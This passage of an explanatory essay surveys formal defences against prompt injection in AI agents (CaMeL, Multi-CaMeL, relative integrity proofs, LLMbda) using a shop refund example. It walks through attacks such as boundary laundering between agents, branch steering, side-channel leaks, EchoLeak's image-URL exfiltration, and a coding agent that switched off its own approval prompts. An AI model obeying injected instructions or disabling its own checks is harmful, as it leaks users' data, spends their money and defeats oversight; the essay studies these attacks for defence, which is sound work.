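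COBRA doesn't count repeated operations either. If 1,000 customers each falsely report a cracked £80 kettle, the shop loses £80,000 even though no refund breaks a rule. The shop could set a daily ceiling on automatic refunds and send any beyond it to staff. It could also stop paying automatically when an unusual share of buyers report the same fault, though a bad batch of kettles would then create a lot of work for staff.

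### Plans that pass through several agents

A fixed plan can also fail when agents hand work to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an orchestrating agent used a database agent and a notification agent. All three ran CaMeL with its data policies switched off. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to also email the applicants' details to an outsider.

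The plans of the orchestrating agent and the database agent stayed the same, as CaMeL guarantees. But the orchestrating agent put the summary, including the injection, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the message as its user's request, so its planning model read the injection and added a step that sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it is passed to the next.

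Their extension, Multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so if the shop added an assistant that recommends which claims to approve, it would have to send that assistant the customer's summary as a value, with the summary's labels attached.

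The researchers tested five models on 949 attacks each, using a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with Multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against separate CaMeLs involved boundary laundering. Results varied widely between models. Without CaMeL, the success rate was 36.1% for the older GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5, so this benchmark can't show any benefit for GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that stronger attacks do succeed against every leading model.

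Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that content can still steer a plan's branches. If the orchestrating agent's plan sends one request when a tool returns a certain value and a different request otherwise, whoever controls the value chooses which request is sent. Both requests were in the plan, so under their definition the system has behaved correctly. Their guarantee now covers several agents, but it still only ensures that content cannot add a step.

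### Leaks through side channels

A side channel reveals information through a program's behaviour rather than the data it sends. Tallam and Miller list three that CaMeL's labels don't close. If a plan visits a web page once for each unit of a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. If the plan stops with an error only when a secret has a certain value, the error reveals that value. The time a task takes can also reveal information.

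Garby and colleagues found a subtler gap in how CaMeL's interpreter assigns labels. Suppose the refund plan instead sets a variable called "pay" to "yes", then changes it to "no" if the quarantined model finds no damage. If an injection makes the model report damage, the interpreter skips that change and never updates the label on "pay", so the value still looks trusted even though the email decided it. The same gap can make a secret look public. An outsider can't write such code into the plan, so the leak occurs only if the planning model happens to produce it. Multi-CaMeL builds on the same interpreter and has the same flaw.

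They found another leak in the code around the interpreter. When a plan fails, CaMeL tries again in a loop that runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one yes-or-no fact about it, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. Multi-CaMeL avoids this by not retrying.

Side channels can also help with steering. If the shop pays automatic refunds within a minute and staff take a day, a customer can tell from the delay which branch the email reached. Somebody with several orders could try different wording on each. To hide the difference, the shop could send every decision at the same time the next morning, but customers with cracked kettles would wait a little longer.

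### Tasks that a fixed plan leaves unfinished

Agents built on these designs leave some tasks unfinished. The banking tests show that CaMeL's policies cause part of this loss, because many ordinary tasks involve acting on something an outsider wrote. Asking users to approve doubtful cases can recover some tasks, as long as they keep reading the requests.

Committing to a plan in advance lowers task completion even without security policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks and found that CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can make an extra tool call, whereas a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches its planning model wrote in advance. In some runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned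 data for nearby ones, and the plan continued unchanged.

Stronger models lose fewer points. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest in that study, lost 13.4 points with CaMeL and less than one point more with Multi-CaMeL. They are better at foreseeing what a plan will need, so the loss may continue to shrink as models improve.

Computer use is harder with a fixed plan. Foerster and colleagues took 109 tasks that an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete when it could look at the screen before each step. With a fixed plan, it completed 31 at the first attempt and 62 within five. The newer Sonnet 5 also did worse in Zingrillo and colleagues' tests, completing 184 of 361 tasks as an ordinary agent and 140 under COBRA, with up to five attempts at each.

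The shop avoids most of this problem. It handles the same kind of request every day, so a programmer can write the plan once, see which emails it handles badly and add branches for them. Emails that fit no branch go to staff. But an email can reach any branch added to save staff time. If the shop starts replacing cracked coffee machines automatically, at £600 each, the most it can lose to a false "yes" rises from £80 to £600.

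## What "not subverted" means and what has been proved

A shop that refunds £80 for an undamaged kettle may have run its plan exactly as the programmer wrote it. Whether the customer subverted the orchestrator then depends on the definition of subversion. Computer scientists have proposed several exact definitions, and in 2026 researchers published computer-checked proofs that apply some of them to AI agents.

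### The classic criterion

In 1977 Kenneth Biba described a model of integrity in which every program and piece of data has a level of trust, and information may not flow from a lower level to a higher one. Under its strict rules, a highly trusted payment program can't read a stranger's email. Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, concerns what a system does rather than what it may read. They used it to protect secrets, by requiring that ordinary users see the same outputs whatever the secret inputs are. The integrity version, which the refund pipeline doesn't satisfy, requires that trusted outputs stay the same whatever the untrusted inputs are.

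A useful agent breaks this rule by design. If a user asks it to pay a bill, it has to take the amount from the bill, and whoever wrote the bill chose that amount. The usual remedy is endorsement, in which a programmer marks where untrusted data may count as trusted, normally after a check. The shop's programmer can do this once, because the refund plan never changes. A general assistant works from a new plan for each request, and *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* points out that somebody would have to write new endorsements each time.

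### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

In two papers published in November 2026, Dongol, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, compares the agent with a reference agent instead of a written policy. The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor. Its model reads emails and invoices for the facts they contain but never follows instructions in them. An agent has relative integrity if, given the same trusted inputs, an outsider can make it do only what an outsider could also make the reference agent do.

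R(t) earlier stood for the set of outputs that an outsider can obtain when the trusted input is t. Here an output is the full record of a run, which lists the trusted inputs and the agent's effects in the order they occurred. An effect is a tool call that the monitor allowed. For a deterministic agent that always starts with the same memory, relative integrity requires

R_agent(t) ⊆ R_reference(t)

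unless R_agent(t) has only one member. In that case the content had no influence, so any misbehaviour must have another cause. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* gives the example of an agent that pays both Bob and Mallory whatever the invoice says, which has a bug but isn't vulnerable to injection. The order of the record matters because an attacker might delay a payment until after the user has cancelled it. The list of payments would look normal, but the reference would never pay after a cancellation.

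A researcher proves that an agent has relative integrity by showing that the reference can match each of the agent's steps. One run that the reference cannot match is enough to refute it. Most of the refutations count tool calls. For example, if the plan contains one payment command and never returns to it, a run with two payments refutes relative integrity.

### Four invoices

Suppose a user asks an agent to "pay the invoice in Bob's latest email", and the agent follows any instructions in the invoice. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* considers four invoices.

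| What the invoice contains | What the agent does | Could any invoice make the reference do this? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary bill | Pays Bob | Yes, this one |
| An instruction to change the payee to Mallory | Pays Mallory | Yes, one that names Mallory in the payee field |
| An instruction to pay Mallory £1,000 as well | Makes two payments | No, because the plan pays once |
| An instruction to delete Bob's email afterwards | Pays Bob and deletes the email | No, because the plan deletes nothing |

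Relative integrity rules out the extra payment and the deletion but allows the changed payee, because the reference may read a different invoice from the one the agent read. An attacker who can write "change the payee to Mallory" can usually write Mallory's name in the payee field instead, so the attacker gained nothing when the model followed the instruction.

Mallory still has the money, and the user might object to that. The paper replies that an attack which works equally well on the reference exploits a weakness in the reference, and that the weakness should be fixed there, for example by changing the plan. The user's plan took the payee from a document that a stranger could write, so it would have paid Mallory even with a perfectly resistant model.

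That reply correctly locates the fault, but it also makes relative integrity a poor guide to whether money is safe. The original refund pipeline satisfies relative integrity, because a model that ignores instructions in emails would still extract a stranger's account number from a politely worded one. The complaint about a kettle's colour, with its hidden instruction to answer "yes", also passes, because a false report of a crack would have produced the same refund. So relative integrity permits branch steering whenever some other email would lead a model that ignores instructions in emails down the same branch. Qu and colleagues' judgment integrity is stricter here, because it depends on whether an irrelevant addition changed the answer to this particular email.

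The comparison is still useful because it separates proving relative integrity from verifying particular rules. If an agent has relative integrity, any rule about effects that holds for the reference also holds for every run of the agent that content can influence. The shop would still have to add a rule that refunds go only to the account that paid, but it could verify that rule on the reference without considering injections.

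### Leaks, and why two properties aren't enough

Relative security is the corresponding property for secrets. It comes from research on processors that save time by running instructions early, before it is clear whether they are needed. Doing so should reveal nothing that running the program in order wouldn't. For an agent, Dongol defines a leak as a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same content, the user's secrets differ, and the attacker sees different results. Relative security allows a leak only if the attacker could also have told those two secrets apart through the reference, perhaps by sending different content.

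Suppose a user lets an agent send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar reveals nothing that a genuine request wouldn't, so relative security holds. If the agent also holds a password-reset code and an injection makes it send the code, relative security fails, because no email would make the reference send it.

Another example from Dongol shows how much the property can miss. In it, the reference accepts one guess at a secret code and returns only whether the guess is right. An attacker can tell any two codes apart by guessing one of them, so an injection that reveals the whole code passes, even though an honest attacker with one guess at a four-digit code would have a one in 10,000 chance of getting it right. Dongol also defines a stricter version, which this injection fails, where the input to the reference may not depend on the secrets.

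A support desk in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* has a similar weakness. Its plan reads a customer's credential, such as a name and postcode, and their order details from trusted records. It then reads an email and uses a quarantined model to check whether the email contains the credential. If the model returns yes, the plan replies with the order details; otherwise it refuses. An attacker who doesn't know the credential writes that the desk has already verified them, and the model returns yes.

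The desk has relative security because the reference also lets an attacker test a guessed credential and so distinguish one customer's from another's. It also has relative integrity because an honest customer who quotes the right credential receives the same reply. But the attacker's one email works for every customer, while any email to the reference can unlock at most one customer's orders. The two properties don't rule this out because they may rely on different runs of the reference, one in which a failed guess reveals something and another in which a correct credential gets the order details.

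Relative robustness closes the gap by requiring, in addition to relative integrity, that the reference runs that reproduce a leak also reproduce the agent's effects. For the support desk, one email to the reference would have to obtain two customers' details, which is impossible. The paper proves that the desk has relative robustness exactly when its model never accepts the same email for two different valid credentials.

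Nobody can check a language model's answer to every possible email, so the repair has ordinary code make the decision instead. The model extracts a credential from the email without seeing the correct one, and the code compares the two. The desk then has relative robustness whatever the model does, though it will turn honest customers away if the model extracts their credentials incorrectly.

Recorded attacks show that this failure can happen in practice. In the online game Tensor Trust, players protect an account with a prompt that contains an access code, and a language model decides who gets in. One 18-character input, which described the correct code without giving it, opened 43 accounts that had 36 different codes between them. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* replays the recorded answers with an imaginary secret record behind each account, and the input obtains all 43 records.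 The attack fails when ordinary software, rather than the model, compares the access codes. The 43 accounts are the successes among 77 suitable ones, and the recordings are more than two years old, so these results don't measure how often current models would fail.

### Verdicts on known attacks

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* applies the three properties to simplified models of published attacks. Relative robustness fails whenever either of the others does.

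| Case | Relative security | Relative integrity | Relative robustness | A fix that restores all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo banking task | Holds | Fails | Fails | Allow payments only to the user's known billers |
| EchoLeak | Fails | Holds | Fails | Block picture requests once the agent has read outside text |
| CVE-2025-53773 | Holds | Fails | Fails | Keep the approval settings out of the agent's reach |
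| Support desk | Holds | Holds | Fails | Compare credentials in ordinary code |

In the banking task, a bill contains an instruction to also pay the attacker a fixed sum. Following the instruction reveals nothing the attacker didn't write, but it adds a payment. The list of billers blocks payments to any other account, but an injection could still make the agent pay a listed biller twice.

EchoLeak, which leaked private data through an image's URL, passes relative integrity because Copilot's answers could contain images anyway, and an email that already contained the same URL could have produced the same request. It fails relative security because the reference can't let the URL vary with the user's data while the email stays the same. If the plan had allowed only text in answers, relative integrity would have failed too.

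In CVE-2025-53773, the coding agent switched off its own approval prompts and then ran a command. The command in the published demonstration only opened a calculator, so it revealed no secrets, but the reference would never have run it.

A system that passes a test for leaks may therefore still be open to hijacking, and vice versa. Common defences may also prevent one but not the other. The two papers evaluate these defences on small example agents.

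| Defence | Relative security | Relative integrity | Relative robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revoke every tool that an injection could call, no later than the first outside text | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Revoke the tools after the agent has read outside text and a secret | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Allow a tool only with listed argument values | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Give outside text to a quarantined model, without labels | Fails | Holds | Fails |
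| Do the same, with labels that stop private data from being sent | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Ask the user to approve the next use of a tool | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Ask the user to approve the exact call | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Mark outside text and tell the model not to obey it | Fails | Fails | Fails |

When a user approves the next use of a tool, an injected call can use up the approval before the planned call does. If Alice approves the next use of her email tool so that she can send a reply, the injected call can go first and send her private data, and the monitor then refuses her reply. Approving the exact call prevents this, but an attacker who can time the messages may still learn something. If the injected call happens to match Alice's reply, it goes out one step early, which reveals that the private data and the reply are the same.

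Some of the passes are narrow. The verdict on listed argument values covers only two particular injections, and Dongol describes another that gets through. It makes the agent fetch a permitted page if a secret is zero and a forbidden page otherwise, so an attacker who can see whether the request went out learns whether the secret is zero.

### Revoking tools at the first outside text

The most general result about these defences concerns the first row of the table, which Dongol calls a fence. An injection can't influence the agent before it reads anything from outside. Once it has, the monitor refuses every call an injection could request. A refused call has no effect, so the reference can wait while the agent makes it, and the two agents' records still match. The proof covers every plan and every choice of which text the model obeys, provided each injection is a single tool call and nothing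 restores access to the refused tools.

A fence also blocks the plan's own calls. An agent that loses its payment tool when it reads a bill can't pay the bill. This failure violates none of the three properties, because the reference runs under the same monitor and can't pay either. A monitor that refused every call would satisfy all three, so developers have to measure separately whether the agent still does its job.

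The shop can't isolate its refund tool from the email, because it has to read the email before it can pay. The theorem wouldn't help with the shop's model anyway, because that model never requests a tool. It only supplies a value that the plan uses in its own call. Researchers have to verify each design of this kind separately, as with the support desk.

Changing the set of tools can also change the verdict. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent is secure if it can only read the inbox or only fetch web pages, but leaks when it can do both. Removing a tool can turn a pass into a fail too. If the plan openly sends a secret to the attacker, an injection that leaks the same secret through a web address reveals nothing new. Once the monitor blocks the open route, the same injection counts as a leak. A team would therefore have to repeat the analysis whenever it added or removed a tool.

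### What the proofs take for granted

Every verdict in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* has a proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, except the Tensor Trust replay, which a script checks. The development behind Dongol's companion paper is about 31,600 lines long. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, helped write the theorems and proofs, and Isabelle checked them all. A reader can trust that the conclusions follow from the definitions and assumptions, so only those are open to doubt.

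The proofs assume that the user, the plan and the monitor are trustworthy. Dongol lists seven conditions that the running system must also meet:

- A trusted interpreter runs the plan, and the model can't skip or change its steps.
- Every tool call and every reading of outside text passes through the monitor, one at a time.
- Outside text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the reading.
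- The attacker can't see which calls the monitor refuses.
- The attacker can't see the agent's internal steps, so displaying an answer must not load a picture from the attacker's server.
- A new session clears everything the model has kept from outside text.
- Outsiders can't write to any source that the plan trusts, which excludes a calendar that accepts strangers' invitations.

Many of the flaws in real products broke one of these conditions. n8n's form code let a visitor's text run as an expression, and several of the agents that load skills had ways around their own approval rules. The proofs assume the second and fourth premises of the immunity argument and much of the third, so they can't be evidence for those premises.

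The proofs don't cover side channels, denial of service, systems of several agents, or tools whose answer depends on the question, such as a search engine run by the attacker. They also don't cover agents with no fixed plan, because there is no reference to compare them with. The proofs let an attacker choose when the model obeys, but only on a schedule fixed in advance, so they don't cover a model that sees a refusal and then tries something else, like the one that attacked ScopeGate.

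### Noninterference with marked exceptions

In February 2026, Garby and colleagues instead kept the classic criterion. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value is labelled as untrusted, secret, both or neither. They proved that if two runs start with inputs that differ only in their untrusted values, any result labelled as trusted will be the same. Because language models answer partly at random, the theorem compares probabilities instead of single answers. Untrusted content may still affect whether the program finishes.

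The theorem covers every program in the language, including code a model writes while the agent runs. It therefore rules out the gap the same researchers found in CaMeL's labels, which could make a secret look public.

An agent that could never act on outside text would be useless, so LLMbda has an explicit command for endorsement. In one example from Garby and colleagues, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few fixed categories, and the program endorses the category for use in a reply's subject line. With eight categories, the email's sender controls at most three bits of the reply. A second theorem shows that endorsing a value can't expose a secret, whatever content the attacker chooses.

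They tested an agent written in this language on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with three models. It completed between 65% and 75% of the tasks, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its policies on. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both in the same case, where the user asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file that the attacker had replaced. The plan had endorsed the file's contents. Without endorsement, the agent resisted this attack, but one of the models completed 30 of 48 runs instead of 36.

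That attack is nearly the same as the invoice with the changed payee. The relative approach accepts such a payment, and LLMbda allows it once the plan has endorsed the file, so both leave the user to decide whether a stranger's document should name the payee. LLMbda's advantage is that the decision appears as a command in the code, where a reviewer can find it. But the planning model writes that command, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops the model from endorsing too freely.

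### From a proof to running code

Most of these theorems describe a mathematical model of an agent, so someone still has to show that the real program matches it. The EchoLeak model in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* leaves out the injection detector and the link filter that the real attack evaded. The model's verdict therefore explains why the design was weak but doesn't show whether Microsoft's repair works. The paper also matches VS Code's later changes to the second of the paper's own fixes for CVE-2025-53773, which keeps the settings out of the agent's reach. That match is informal, and VS Code's check on sensitive files has gaps that Microsoft acknowledges.

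The gap between the proofs and the running system is smallest for Garby and colleagues, because their theorems describe the same interpreter that runs their agents. The proofs don't cover the code that contacts the language model over the network. The bank in their tests was a simulation written in LLMbda, and they name the connection to real tools as a limitation.

Other teams test whether the program and its model agree. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) proves properties of a small program that decides whether an agent's actions may go ahead. The researchers tried to check the deployed code directly, but the checking tool got stuck in the standard library before it reached the program's own logic. They instead ran the program and the model on identical random sequences of operations and compared their decisions after every step. The work as a whole uncovered two defects that ordinary testing had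 missed.

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) reports no disagreements in more than 70,000 such random sequences. A test of that size would very probably have found a disagreement if they occurred in more than about one in 23,000 sequences. But that figure holds only for sequences drawn in the same way, and attackers don't choose their inputs at random. A random test might never produce the unusual form submission that n8n's code misread.

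Even a perfect match leaves some software unverified. *L3M* (2026), which describes an agent system built in Lean, states what each of its theorems assumes. None of them covers the whole process of loading an extension, and a proof that the system may admit a plugin does not establish what the plugin will do. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes verified security software written by AI agents, and notes that an unverified compiler turns it into the machine code that runs.

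That paper's other concern is "a correct proof of a wrong specification". *Pre-QED* (2026) describes this as the main danger now that AI agents can write proofs with little effort, because a team may call a library verified when the theorem covers only one sequence of calls. It proposes proving the property for every sequence that the library's rules allow.

The shop could easily make this mistake. A proof that no single refund exceeds the purchase price is correct, and it is compatible with two refunds of £50 on order 1001. The shop needs a theorem about every sequence of emails u₁, …, uₙ:

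total refunded on order 1001 after u₁, …, uₙ ≤ £80

It should also prove that all the money goes to the account that paid. Neither statement needs a reference agent or any assumption about the language model, and a separate refund checker might be small enough for both to be proved. The proof would have to cover two emails that arrive at the same time and a payment that the system retries after a network failure. It would also assume that the purchase price and the account number in the order database are correct.
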